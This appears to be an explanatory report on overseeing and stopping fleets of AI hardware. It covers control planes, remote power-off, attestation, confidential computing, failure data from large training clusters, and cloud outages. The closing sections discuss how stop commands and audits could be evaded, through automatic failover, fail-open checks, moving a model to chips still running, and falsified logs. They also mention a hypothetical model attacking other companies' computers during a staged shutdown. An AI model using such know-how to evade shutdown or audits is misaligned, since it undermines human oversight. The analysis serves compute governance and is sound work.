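# Governing remotely managed fleets of AI hardware

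## How a fleet of AI hardware is run from a distance

Developers train and run large AI models on specialised chips in data centres that hold thousands of them. The staff who look after these machines work mostly over a network, sometimes from another country. They start and end jobs, read temperatures and error logs, install software and cut the power to faulty servers. Engineers built these network channels for maintenance and billing.

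Regulators and AI companies could also use them to check what AI hardware is doing and stop it if necessary. Without that ability, a duty to report very large training runs, or a promise to pause one, means little. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that the companies that rent out computing power are well placed to help. These companies already secure the machines and keep records of their use. They could also verify some of what customers declare and withdraw access from those who break the rules. How much of this is practical depends on how the hardware works and who administers it.

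### From the chip to the fleet

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI. The best-known kind is the GPU, or graphics processing unit, which chip makers first designed for video games. It contains many small cores that apply the same simple operation to arrays of numbers at once, which suits the matrix multiplications that make up most of a neural network's computation.

A node is a server that usually holds several accelerators along with ordinary processors (CPUs), storage and network cards. The CPU runs the main program and sends parts of the work to the accelerators. A fast network connects nodes into a cluster so that they can work on a single job. The data centre is the building that supplies clusters with electricity, cooling and outside connections. A fleet is all the nodes that one operator administers as a single pool, often across several sites.

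The control plane is the software that gives these machines their instructions. It is separate from the computing itself, so a node can keep multiplying matrices after the control plane fails, and the control plane can work normally even when nothing is running on the machines.

### One job on its way through the fleet

A customer who rents part of a fleet, called a tenant, might want to train a model on a thousand GPUs. The tenant sends the control plane a program and a request for hardware. If the account is in order, the request goes to the scheduler, the software that decides which job runs on which nodes.

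*Kant* (2025) describes how a scheduling system for large AI clusters decides which GPUs to give each job. The scheduler monitors the health of each GPU and the hardware around it, and takes account of how the devices connect to one another. It then assigns specific GPUs along with the network cards closest to them. It starts a job that spans many nodes only when every part of the job has a place. Otherwise, a thousand-GPU job could hold 990 GPUs idle while it waited for the last ten.

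A tenant receives either a virtual server or a "bare metal" server. On a virtual server, the provider runs its own software, the hypervisor, beneath the tenant's operating system. On a bare metal server, the tenant is responsible for all the software on the node. Heim and colleagues point out that the provider still controls the network in this case, but has a harder time collecting detailed measurements from inside the machine.

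While the job runs, a small monitoring program on each node, called an agent (unrelated to AI agents), sends out telemetry, which is the machine's measurements of itself. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI accelerators, lists the main measurements in its announcement of a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. They include power, temperature, utilisation, memory bandwidth, hardware errors, and the versions of drivers and firmware (the low-level software that starts a device and controls its hardware). These readings show how hard a GPU is working and whether it is about to fail, but they do not include the tenant's code or data. If they indicate a problem, the operator can use the control plane to move the job elsewhere or change a setting such as the power limit.

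All of this requires the node's main system to be running. When it isn't, administrators can still use the baseboard management controller, a second, much smaller computer in the server with its own network address and firmware. NVIDIA's *Redfish Commands for Compute Tray* describes what an administrator with the right password can do through the controller using Redfish, an industry standard for such commands. The administrator can cut the power immediately without waiting for the operating system to shut down, or simulate unplugging the power cord and plugging it back in. They can also use a text console even when no operating system is running, and set the machine to stay off when electricity returns after a power failure. According to NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support*, the controller can also read sensors and health logs, set the order in which the machine tries boot sources, and cap the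 machine's power.

This is about the strongest way to stop a node short of using the building's circuit breakers, and it comes as ordinary maintenance equipment. An intruder could use it just as effectively. NVIDIA tells administrators to change the default password immediately after a factory reset, and to turn off an older remote-management protocol if they don't need it.

### How an update reaches a node

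Drivers, operating systems and settings usually travel through the control plane, while firmware can go through the management controller. NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* describes the procedure for one of its systems. The administrator sends a package to the controller's address, and the controller updates the components of the GPU tray in parallel, including the GPUs' start-up firmware and the switches that link the GPUs. The administrator then checks that a background copy has finished and power-cycles the whole system. Operators schedule updates carefully, partly because any job on the node has to end or move before the power cycle. A bad update can also disable every machine it reaches, so a careful operator tries it on a few nodes first.

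The owner of an H100, a widely used Hopper-generation NVIDIA GPU, chooses when to install a firmware update, but only NVIDIA can produce one that the chip will accept. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the chip's security design. When the chip starts, a small security processor inside it checks NVIDIA's digital signature on the firmware before launching it.

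### Attestation: checking the software from outside

An outsider usually checks what a node is running through attestation, in which the device produces a signed report that someone elsewhere can use to check its identity and software. Simply querying the node isn't enough, because whoever has tampered with the software can also make it return the expected answer. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes the general scheme. For a GPU, it works roughly as follows.

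1. At the factory the maker puts a secret key into the chip. In the H100, Gu and colleagues report, the key sits in fuses that nobody can rewrite, it is unique to that chip, and a single security processor has access to it.
2. As the device starts, one layer of software measures the next before launching it. A measurement here is typically a short fingerprint computed from the code, which comes out differently if anyone has altered the code.
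3. The party doing the checking, the verifier, sends the device an unpredictable number that it has not used before.
4. The device puts that number and the measurements into a report and signs it. On a Hopper GPU, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes, the signing key is one that the chip derives afresh at start-up. The permanent device key vouches for the new key, and certificates link the device key back to NVIDIA.
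5. The verifier checks the certificates, the signature and the number, and compares the measurements with reference values, the known fingerprints of approved versions.

The fresh number matters because without it a dishonest owner could record one good report and replay it for ever.

A passing result supports only the conclusion that a genuine chip recently started with approved software. Birkholz and colleagues note that the device's state may change immediately after it produces the report. They also distinguish genuine devices from authorised ones. A company may want only its own laptops on its network, even if other laptops of the same make are healthy. Similarly, the maker's certificate on a GPU does not establish who is using it. The scheme also depends on the factory keeping its signing keys secure, since anyone who steals them can forge reports.

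Attestation only produces a result, and another party or mechanism has to act on it, for instance by withholding a decryption key. If the verifier can't be reached, there is no result, and the default in *RFC 9334* is to treat a device as non-compliant until a good result arrives. The document also describes a use in which a protected timer in the device forces a restart when fresh, favourable results stop arriving.

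### What confidential computing hides

On an ordinary rented server, the provider controls the hypervisor, and anyone who controls the hypervisor could read the tenant's memory. Providers promise not to do this. Confidential computing replaces part of that promise with hardware that hides the tenant's data and code from the machine's operator.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes confidential computing on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. The tenant's virtual server runs in encrypted memory that the provider's software cannot read or alter. The links between the CPU and GPU, and between GPUs, are also encrypted. This protects the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), users' prompts, the generated text and the intermediate values of the calculation. The GPU releases the keys for a session only after attestation succeeds,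 so the tenant can confirm that the protection is on before sending anything secret.

The provider still knows who rents the nodes, how many and for how long, and it can still meter their electricity and network traffic and turn them off. According to Gu and colleagues, the guarantees cover confidentiality and integrity but not availability, so whoever controls the host can deny service at will. The guarantees also exclude sophisticated physical attacks on the chip. The hardware is a weaker basis for regulation because NVIDIA has published so little about its internals. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct much of the design from patents and intercepted messages, and even then could not determine which of two processors on the chip performs some of the key steps.

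The technique makes oversight harder by hiding the model from the provider, but it might also let a developer prove a particular fact to a regulator, such as that a certain safety test was run on a certain model, without handing over the code. Heim and colleagues thought this promising in 2024 but noted that nobody had fully validated it in production.

### Training and inference as loads

Even when a job's contents are hidden, its overall pattern of activity is visible. That pattern differs between training, in which a model learns from a large body of data, and inference, in which a finished model answers requests. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a frontier training run uses tens of thousands of accelerators at a fairly constant rate. Its nodes exchange data with each other in regular patterns and exchange little with the internet. Inference rises and falls with demand, and an operator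 can spread it over many separate copies of the model, each of which responds to requests from outside.

Halting inference cuts off users within seconds, whereas halting a training run delays a product that nobody has yet. Some operators therefore pause training routinely. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) describes a system that runs training experiments on idle GPUs from the clusters that serve live products and returns the GPUs when demand rises. It stores files and experiment history separately, so work can resume when GPUs become free.

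### Who holds which lever

The three powers discussed so far are seeing what a machine is doing, configuring it, and stopping it. Different parties hold these powers to different degrees.

| Party | See | Configure | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Reports that owners send to its services | Writes and signs firmware, which the owner installs | No everyday switch; can decline to sign new firmware or vouch for a device |
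| Data-centre operator | Power draw, heat, equipment on the premises | Power supply, cooling, cabling | Cuts electricity or network lines |
| Cloud provider | Customer records, machine hours, telemetry | Scheduler, network, firmware, hypervisor where there is one | Closes accounts, ends jobs, powers off nodes |
| AI developer | Its model, training data and usage logs | The model and the software around it | Ends its training runs, withdraws its model |
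| Tenant | Its own code, data and results | Its virtual server, or all software on a bare-metal node | Ends its own jobs |
| Regulator | Records that the law lets it demand | Nothing directly; sets requirements for others | Orders one of the others to act |

One company often holds several of these roles. A developer that rents hardware is a tenant, but one with its own data centres also has the provider's controls. Heim and colleagues see the second case as a problem because there is no independent provider that might check the developer's activity or refuse a request. They suggest direct inspections and whistleblower schemes as possible substitutes.

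A party that holds one of the powers does not necessarily hold the others. NVIDIA's monitoring agent is read-only, so it can report on a node but cannot change its configuration. A provider whose tenant uses confidential computing can switch off a model but cannot inspect it. Stopping can also be imprecise. According to the 2024 assessment by Heim and colleagues, a provider could easily close a customer's account but could not single out one dangerous model among that customer's jobs without looking at code or data. The chip maker's signature determines which firmware will start, but the chip maker needs the owner's cooperation to install a new version.

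### Four questions

Any rule that relies on remote control of AI hardware therefore has to answer four questions.

- **Who can give the command?** This means both the party with the legal right and the party with the password, who may work for different companies.
- **What can they see?** A bill for machine hours, a power reading, a signed list of software and the model itself support very different conclusions.
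- **What can they stop?** It may be one job, one customer, one node or the entire fleet.
- **What happens if the channel fails or the owner resists?** An ordinary node whose owner unplugs the management network goes on computing. A node with a timer that demands regular approval restarts or shuts down, and does the same to an honest owner whose connection has broken.

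## Keeping one large training cluster working: Meta's Llama 3 run

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 language model, released in 2024, on 16,384 H100 GPUs. The company owned the chips, ran the data centres and wrote the training software, so it could inspect a node or switch it off without anyone else's consent. Its engineers published how often the run stopped and why. There are now larger clusters, and later accounts from Meta and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, show which of the Llama 3 cluster's problems grow with size.

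### 419 unexpected stops in 54 days

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of the run, during which the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of those stops, for instance to upgrade firmware or change a setting. The other 419 were unexpected.

| Cause | Stops | Share of the 419 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU, no further detail | 148 | 35.3% |
| Memory stacked beside the GPU (HBM3) | 72 | 17.2% |
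| Software bugs | 54 | 12.9% |
| Other GPU faults | 48 | 11.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned maintenance on a server | 32 | 7.6% |
| Everything else (disks, power supplies, network cards and so on) | 30 | 7.2% |

These shares are calculated from Meta's counts. The published table gives 30.1% for the first line, which appears to be a misprint, and the published total for all GPU faults (58.7%) repeats the error. Based on the counts, that total is 64%. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

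The job still spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times, and software handled the other problems. The count of three presumably covers only restarting the job, since software can't replace a broken GPU.

### Why one node holds up the others

A model of this size doesn't fit on one GPU, so the training program splits it across many. Some GPUs hold slices of the same layer, others hold successive layers, and groups of GPUs work on different portions of the training data. In each training step, the GPUs calculate how the model's weights should change, then exchange and combine the results. The next step cannot start until every GPU's results have arrived.

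A failed GPU therefore stops the whole job, and a slow one delays all the others. If a step normally takes 20 seconds and one GPU needs 22, every other GPU waits two seconds in each step. The cluster loses about 9% of its output, equivalent to leaving about 1,500 of the 16,384 GPUs idle.

Slow nodes are also harder to find than dead ones. They pass simple tests, and Meta's engineers found that the problem often looked like a slow network. The engineers wrote tools that ranked the most suspicious exchanges between GPUs, and checking the top few was usually enough to find the slow node. Network congestion can cause similar slowdowns, and *MCCL* (2026) cites measurements in which these lasted 72 minutes on average.

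Removing every node that seems slow would be a poor policy, though. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025), a study of jobs on a ByteDance cluster, traced most slowdowns to the training program, which divided the work unevenly or paused at different moments on different machines to clear unused memory. Faulty machines were rarely the cause, but when they were, they slowed the job severely.

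A wrong setting can do as much damage as a worn-out part. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a job that slowed down after engineers ran a diagnostic program. The program had removed a lock on the GPUs' clock frequency, and the GPUs then ran slower.

At the scale of Meta's training clusters, the software can't always be identical on every node (Meta, 2024). The software that a job brings with it, including CUDA (NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs), is always the same across the job's nodes. Firmware and other low-level components may differ for a short time, because installing them can take hours or require a reboot. These components have to be compatible, and Meta tests for that. It still tries to keep clusters uniform, because faults are much harder to trace when the nodes differ. A new CUDA version can require a new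 driver on every node before anyone can use it.

Meta delivers the low-level upgrades through what it calls maintenance trains. Software takes a small group of servers out of service, applies every upgrade that is due, checks the servers, returns them to service and moves on to the next group. Larger groups interrupt jobs less often but leave more hardware idle at once. A train halts automatically when spare capacity runs low, and the gradual schedule also limits how many servers a faulty configuration change can affect.

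### One failure from start to finish

Suppose a GPU disappears from its server's internal connection, a common fault. The sequence below combines ByteDance's ByteRobust system with practice at Meta, including in its research clusters. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes those clusters.

1. **Detection.** A monitoring program on each node looks for trouble every few seconds. ByteRobust notices a lost GPU within about 10 seconds and a crashed operating system within 2. Without these checks, the job would hang until a time limit of around ten minutes expired. Meta's research clusters run health checks every five minutes, and the scheduler also counts a node as failed if it stops responding altogether.
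2. **Isolation.** When the evidence points clearly to one machine, the controller stops the job and removes that machine. It is slower to act on network alerts, because some connections recover by themselves. If a job hangs and no machine has reported an error, ByteRobust compares what the program is doing on every node, looks for the outliers and removes the whole group that they share. In a 9,600-GPU job that can mean eight machines, of which only one or two are faulty.
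3. **Replacement.** Spare machines wait with their software already installed. ByteDance estimates from past failures how many it needs to cover 99% of cases, and for a job on 1,024 machines the answer was four.
4. **Restart.** All the GPUs load the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights and the other information that training needs in order to resume. They then repeat whatever work followed it. ByteRobust keeps checkpoints in the ordinary memory of the nodes, with a second copy on a machine outside the group that it might remove together with the first.
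5. **Repair.** Engineers or automatic tests examine the removed node. A reboot may be enough. Meta (2024), in a separate post about training at scale, describes returning parts to the vendor when memory errors exceed the vendor's limit.
6. **Readmission.** On Meta's research clusters the node receives no work until it passes every check. Meta's maintenance software can also make sure that the node has any upgrades it missed.

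The last step matters because if a defective node returns to the pool too early, the scheduler may assign it to the same job, which then fails again. Kokolis and colleagues found that recovery from random failures worked only once they could reliably remove such nodes from the pool.

The whole sequence depends on the fault being visible. Some chips occasionally produce a wrong number without any error message, and Meta (2025) estimates that about one in a thousand devices has such silent faults. Meta runs dedicated tests on its entire fleet every 45 to 60 days, and quicker tests alongside ordinary work. When the GPUs combine their results, a wrong number soon spreads to every machine, which makes its source hard to find.

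People still do much of this diagnostic work. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs, where silent and other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, and each investigation took several hours to several days. In ByteDance's experience, NVIDIA's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of silent faults.

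### From 16,384 GPUs to 100,000

The run had 419 failures in 54 days (1,296 hours), or one every 3.1 hours. Wan and colleagues give 2.78 hours for hardware failures in the same run, but they divide by all 466 stops, including the planned ones. Each GPU averaged one failure in about 50,700 hours of operation, or nearly six years. Failures were frequent because the job used a great many chips and any one could stop it, not because individual chips were especially unreliable.

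At the same rate per chip, a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every

$$3.1 \text{ hours} \times \frac{16{,}384}{100{,}000} \approx 0.51 \text{ hours},$$

or about every 30 minutes. The calculation assumes that failures rise in proportion to the number of chips. Kokolis and colleagues confirmed this for jobs of up to about 4,000 GPUs. It also fits reasonably well at the small end. The team behind *LLM360 K2* (2025), a model trained on 480 GPUs, had hardware trouble almost every week, and Meta's rate would predict a failure every four or five days. The network links could cause failures this often by themselves: *MCCL* cites an estimate that if each link lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would lose its first one in less than half an hour.

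Meta's newer figures fall on either side of the 30-minute estimate. The 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3 (at eight GPUs to a server). Meta had learned to isolate malfunctioning GPUs more aggressively, and the job spent 95–97% of its time on useful training. At that rate, a 100,000-GPU job would fail every 50 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues put the actual interval at that size at 18 minutes. The age of the equipment may be one reason, since Meta has found that some common faults occur mostly early in a server's life. The 30-minute estimate is probably right only to within a factor of two.

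More frequent failures also change how often a job should save its work. Saving takes time, but after a failure the job has to repeat, on average, half of what it did between two checkpoints. *SPARe* (2026) quotes a formula for the interval that keeps the system productive for the largest share of the time:

$$T_c = T_s + \sqrt{T_s^2 + 2T_s(T_f + T_r)}$$

Here $T_c$ is the interval between checkpoints, $T_s$ the time needed to save one, $T_f$ the average time between failures and $T_r$ the time needed to restart. If saving takes 30 seconds and restarting takes ten minutes, the best interval is about 14 minutes when failures come every 3.1 hours on average, and 7 minutes when they come every half hour. ByteDance avoids most of this trade-off by copying the data while the GPUs keep computing, and it can save after every step while slowing training by less than 1%.

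A person can look after a 480-GPU cluster that breaks once a week. The K2 team kept four spare nodes, and after a failure it swapped one in and relaunched the job. At 100,000 GPUs, an engineer who needed half an hour to find a fault would fall behind within the first hour. ByteDance once took more than an hour and a half to diagnose a hang by hand. With its ByteRobust system, the company kept a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs doing useful work for up to 97% of the time. That job was smaller than Llama 3's, so it doesn't show that the same method would be enough for ten times as many GPUs.

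Even a fully automatic restart becomes too slow on larger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a job on about 100,000 GPUs took up to ten minutes, partly because reconnecting the GPUs took 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs. With a failure every 18 minutes and a ten-minute restart after each one, the cluster would spend only 44% of its time training.

Their remedy is to divide the cluster into replicas, groups of several thousand GPUs that each hold a complete copy of the model. When one replica fails, the others continue without it and it catches up later. Meta tried this on 98,000 H100s in twelve replicas by deliberately killing one. The whole job stood still for about three minutes in total, and for the other seven minutes of the repair eleven replicas kept working. The useful share of time would then be

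$$\frac{8 + 7 \times \frac{11}{12}}{18} \approx 80\%.$$

This is a projection from one short experiment. Meta could test the effect on the finished model's quality only with 256 GPUs, where it found no lasting harm.

Because of this automation, a chip maker or regulator could not stop a run by disabling a few nodes. The control software would treat them as broken, bring in spares and continue. In Meta's newer design, a run would continue at eleven-twelfths of its speed even after losing 8,192 GPUs. An order to stop the run would have to reach the people or software in charge of the whole job, and the automatic restart would have to be off.

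Stopping a large cluster suddenly can also strain the electricity grid. When all the GPUs in the Llama 3 cluster paused together, the data centre's power draw could change instantly by tens of megawatts. Meta has since added a mechanism that smooths such changes, so an orderly shutdown of a very large cluster may take a little time.

### What an auditor could learn from the logs

Operators keep these records to repair machines and plan capacity, but the records also contain much of what an auditor would want to know about the size of a training run. Multiplying the number of GPUs in the Llama 3 run by the hours in the 54-day period gives about 21 million GPU-hours, which a regulator can convert into an estimate of FLOP. Kokolis and colleagues analysed eleven months of logs from two of Meta's clusters, covering 4 million jobs and more than 150 million GPU-hours. Jobs on about 4,000 GPUs made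 up less than 1% of all jobs but used 12% of the computing time, so an auditor interested in large runs could ignore most of the entries.

Counting single jobs would be a mistake, however, because one training run can span many jobs. The 466 stops cut the Llama 3 run into pieces that lasted less than three hours on average. On Meta's research clusters, a job that the system restarts automatically keeps its ID, but no job may last longer than seven days, so a run of several months appears under several IDs. Kokolis and colleagues had to join such pieces into "job runs" to measure efficiency. A reporting rule would need a similar definition, or a developer could stay below a threshold by restarting often.

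The recorded causes of failure are less reliable than the hours. Kokolis and colleagues call failure attribution noisy. For example, when one GPU waits too long for another, the timeout may appear on the machine that was working properly. Among the ByteDance jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, 62 incidents in one month had the same symptom, an illegal memory access. Engineers traced 41 to the training code and 21 to the infrastructure.

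Scheduler records and telemetry do not show what a run is for or what data it uses. An entry for 16,384 GPUs looks much the same whether the model will translate text or help someone design a weapon. To learn more, an auditor would have to ask for other files, such as ByteDance's record of every change its engineers make to the code of a running job. That record would show what the engineers were working on and when, but a developer would be far more reluctant to hand it over than a list of machine hours.

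An auditor also can't tell from a log alone whether it is accurate, because the company that runs the cluster writes and stores it. The company could delete a job, or list nodes as under repair while using them to train something else. The failure rate offers a crude check. An auditor would have good reason to question a company that claimed to have used 16,384 GPUs for 54 days with only a dozen unexpected stops. But the rates in Meta's own accounts differ by more than a factor of two, so this check would expose only clumsy falsification.

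Records from a second party would be stronger evidence. Electricity suppliers know how much power a site used, and chip makers know which faulty parts came back. Sometimes several organisations run a cluster together. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a 504-GPU cluster whose operators could see some of its problems only after combining measurements from different organisations. To hide a run on a cluster like that, someone would have to alter more than one company's records.

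## One bad setting sent everywhere: the Google Cloud outage of June 2025

Spare nodes protect a cluster against faults that strike one machine at a time, but not against a bad instruction sent to every machine, because the spares receive it too. This happened at Google Cloud on 12 June 2025, when one faulty database entry caused Google to reject customers' requests around the world for about three hours.

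### How one entry stopped requests worldwide

Programs use Google Cloud by sending it requests, such as to read a file, start a virtual server or query one of Google's Gemini models. Service Control, a program in the control plane, first checks that the customer may make the request and is within its quota (the cap on its use). The outage disrupted the checkout and payment systems of Ventrata, a Google customer, whose *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's full incident report. According to the report, each region (a group of data centres in one part of the world) runs its own Service Control with its own policy database. Because quotas apply worldwide, Google copies changes in these databases to every region almost instantly.

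On 29 May, Google's engineers added a new kind of quota check to Service Control. As a precaution, they installed the new version region by region. But the check would run only after someone entered a policy that used it, and nobody did so during the rollout.

The new code had no error handling, so missing information would crash the whole program. It also had no feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn on a feature for a few internal projects first. The new check did have an off switch, which Google calls a red button.

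Two weeks later, an automated update added a policy with blank fields. Service Control tried to use the missing data and crashed. In every region, it restarted, read the same entry and crashed again. The timeline below combines the full report with Google (2025), a shorter account from the following day, and the status updates in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025). The approximate times after 10:49 are calculated from the start of the errors.

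| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 10:45 | The faulty policy enters the database and reaches all regions within seconds |
| 10:49 | Customers' requests begin to fail |
| About 10:51 | Engineers start work on the problem |
| About 11:00 | They know the cause |
| About 11:15 | The off switch is ready to send out |
| About 11:30 | The off switch has reached every region |
| 12:48 | Google considers the problem under control everywhere except us-central1 |
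| 13:49 | Google's official end of the incident |
| 18:18 | Vertex AI Online Prediction, which serves AI models to customers, recovers last |

When Service Control restarted in us-central1, one of Google's largest regions, so many copies started at once that they overloaded the database they all depended on. Service Control lacked the usual protection, in which each copy waits a random time before trying again and waits longer after each failure. Engineers had to limit how many copies could start and send some of the traffic to other databases, and the region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

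The outage affected more than 70 Google Cloud products, along with Gmail, Google Meet and other office software. It also disrupted companies that relied on Google. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported failures at the web infrastructure company Cloudflare, including in its service for running AI models. Google posted its first notice about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down its status page. Some customers whose monitoring systems ran on Google Cloud received no warning.

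The rented servers kept running. A training run already under way could in principle have continued, while its owner might have been unable to change or delete the servers it was using. A smaller incident three weeks earlier had a similar effect. Commands to create, change or delete virtual servers typically took minutes instead of seconds, and the slowest took hours (Google Cloud, 2025). Some low-priority servers got stuck while shutting down. A regulator who relied on the control plane to stop a dangerous model could therefore lose the ability to stop it while it kept running.

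### CrowdStrike's file on other companies' machines

Google at least owned the machines it had to repair, whereas the security company CrowdStrike did not. CrowdStrike's Falcon software checks customers' computers for signs of attack. According to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*, Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A crash there brings down the whole computer.

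CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) describes a routine file of detection settings that the company sent to its Windows customers on 19 July 2024. The company's Falcon software expected 20 input fields, but the file supplied 21. By Microsoft's count, the file crashed 8.5 million devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the crashes disrupted airlines, banks and shops.

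At CrowdStrike, as at Google, the code had been in place long before the data that triggered the crash. Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* dates the relevant feature to February 2024. CrowdStrike relied on tests from March when it released the July file, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

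CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this didn't fix the computers that had crashed. Customers and partners worked around the clock to restore them, and it took until 29 July to get about 99% of the Windows installations back online. Google's engineers, by contrast, sent their off switch to every region in about 40 minutes. This difference matters for any scheme in which a chip maker or regulator sends commands to hardware that others own.

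### Similar failures at AI services in 2026

The closest parallel among AI services is an outage at OpenAI on 25 July 2026. OpenAI (2026) attributes it to a configuration update that didn't match the running version of an internal service. The service could no longer retrieve user data, so logins and other requests failed across ChatGPT, the Codex coding tool and the platform for outside developers. Engineers undid the change after about 50 minutes and tried to block it from being reinstalled, but a bug made the block ineffective. About an hour and a half later, an automated system reinstalled the configuration and caused a second outage of about half an hour.

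A configuration change had also caused trouble at OpenAI on 2 June. An internal service kept opening connections to a shared system and used up its capacity (OpenAI, 2026). The part of Codex that limits how many requests a customer may send depended on the affected infrastructure. When it stopped getting responses, it rejected customers' requests as though they had exceeded their limits.

Some large outages are not caused by a bad setting. Google's Gemini had problems for about seven hours on 10 June, and Google's *Incident affecting Gemini* (2026) traces them to a badly organised database that could not handle a rise in traffic. On 3 September, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within a few hours of one another, but Tauschek (2026), in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, found no public evidence of a shared fault. OpenAI blamed a routing error, and SpaceX attributed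 Grok's failure to an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

### What a trial on a few machines can catch

The standard defence against bad changes is a staged rollout, in which the operator sends a change to a few machines first and to the rest only if those stay healthy. The number of machines in the trial determines how rare a fault it can find. If a fault crashes a share $p$ of machines at random, the chance that a trial on $n$ machines sees no crash is

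$$(1-p)^n.$$

For a fault that crashes 1% of machines, a trial on 100 machines misses it with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. A trial on 500 misses it only 0.7% of the time. Rarer faults need much larger trials:

| Share of machines that crash | Trial on 100 misses it | Trial on 500 misses it | Trial on 3,000 misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | Almost never |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 5% |
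| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 74% |

Even a fault in the middle row could disrupt an AI developer's work. In a fleet of 100,000 machines, it would disable about 100, and losing a single machine can stop a large training job.

The formula assumes that the trial machines are a random sample. If a fault affects only one model of server and the trial includes none of that model, the trial will miss the fault however many machines take part. A sensible operator therefore includes every type of hardware. The trial also has to run long enough to catch faults that take hours or days to appear.

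### Why the rollout missed Google's fault

In the formula, $p$ is the share of machines that crash *during the trial*. For Google's new quota check, that share was zero because no policy used the check yet. When $p = 0$, the chance of missing the fault is 100%, no matter how many machines are in the trial. Google's rollout eventually covered every region without revealing the fault.

When the policy with the blank fields arrived, $p$ jumped to nearly 1. Testing the policy in one region first would almost certainly have exposed the fault, but Google used staged rollouts only for code and sent data to every region at once.

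Google believes that a feature flag would have caught the problem before it reached customers. This is plausible for the first policy to use the new check, if engineers had turned the check on only for internal projects by then. Once the check was on everywhere, the flag would not have stopped the next policy with a blank field from crashing every region.

Two of Google's other promises go further: it plans to make Service Control cope with bad data, and to copy data to its regions gradually, leaving time to find errors before the data reaches them all. Gradual copying makes new quotas slower to take effect, so a customer might exceed its limit for a while in regions that haven't received the new one, but that is a minor drawback for a quota.

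### One command for every chip

A government that wanted to control AI hardware directly might require every accelerator to accept mandatory updates, or to stop on command. No such channel exists for today's data-centre GPUs, whose owners decide when to install new firmware. If someone built one, a single malformed command could stop most of the world's AI hardware within minutes, in the same way that Google's database and CrowdStrike's file caused their outages. The sender, like CrowdStrike, would not own the machines and might be unable to repair them remotely, particularly if the command had damaged the firmware.

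Customers would also have nowhere else to go. Even in an ordinary outage, AI services are harder to move than websites. CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) quotes a report by ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, according to which the hardware is specialised, expensive and in short supply.

The channel would also attract attackers. At present, someone who wants to shut down several AI companies has to break into each of them. With a universal stop command, an attacker would only need to steal the key used to sign it or deceive the official who holds the key. A hostile government would have an obvious reason to try, and a criminal group hoping for a ransom might too.

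The designers would also have to decide what a chip does when it can't complete a check. Google wants Service Control to "fail open", meaning requests go through if the check breaks. That suits a quota, but it would let an owner evade a stop command by breaking the check. If a chip's licence instead expires when the issuer is unreachable, an outage at the issuer could stop the chip. Codex treated its customers in much the same way on 2 June.

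Engineers have several ways to reduce these risks, and most of them slow the command down.

Suppose a stop command goes to 1% of chips, then 10%, then all of them, with a two-hour wait after each of the first two steps. The last chips would receive it four hours after the first. That delay hardly matters for an update that fixes a security flaw, but a model that is attacking other companies' computers could do a lot of harm in four hours. The owner would also have time to move the model to chips that were still running. Cluster software replaces scattered nodes that fail, so each step would have to stop whole jobs or whole sites.

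Staging does help against attackers if the chips themselves enforce the wait. A thief with a valid key would then also have to wait four hours, and someone might notice in time.

**Regional separation.** Each region could have its own controller and signing key, so that a mistake in one region wouldn't affect the others. A worldwide order would then need a separate decision in each region, and it wouldn't take full effect until the slowest region had acted. This separation works only if nothing else links the regions. Google already had a separate Service Control and database in each region, but automatic copying between the databases linked them.

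A later failure shows how hard such dependencies are to find in advance. On 20 October 2026, one of the three zones in Google's London region lost power. Google had designed its regional services to survive the loss of a zone, but some customers in the other two zones also had trouble. According to Google Cloud (2026), this happened mainly because redirected work overwhelmed the remaining zones and parts of the control plane still depended on the failed zone.

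**Local override.** Staff at the data centre could have the power to reject or undo a bad command. The London incident is a good argument for this. The controller that should have started the emergency generators didn't, because it detected voltage on a power line that workers had disconnected for repairs. When on-site staff tried to use it to switch to another supply, it blocked them for the same reason. They had to connect the standby supply another way, and restored power about 54 minutes after the servers lost it.

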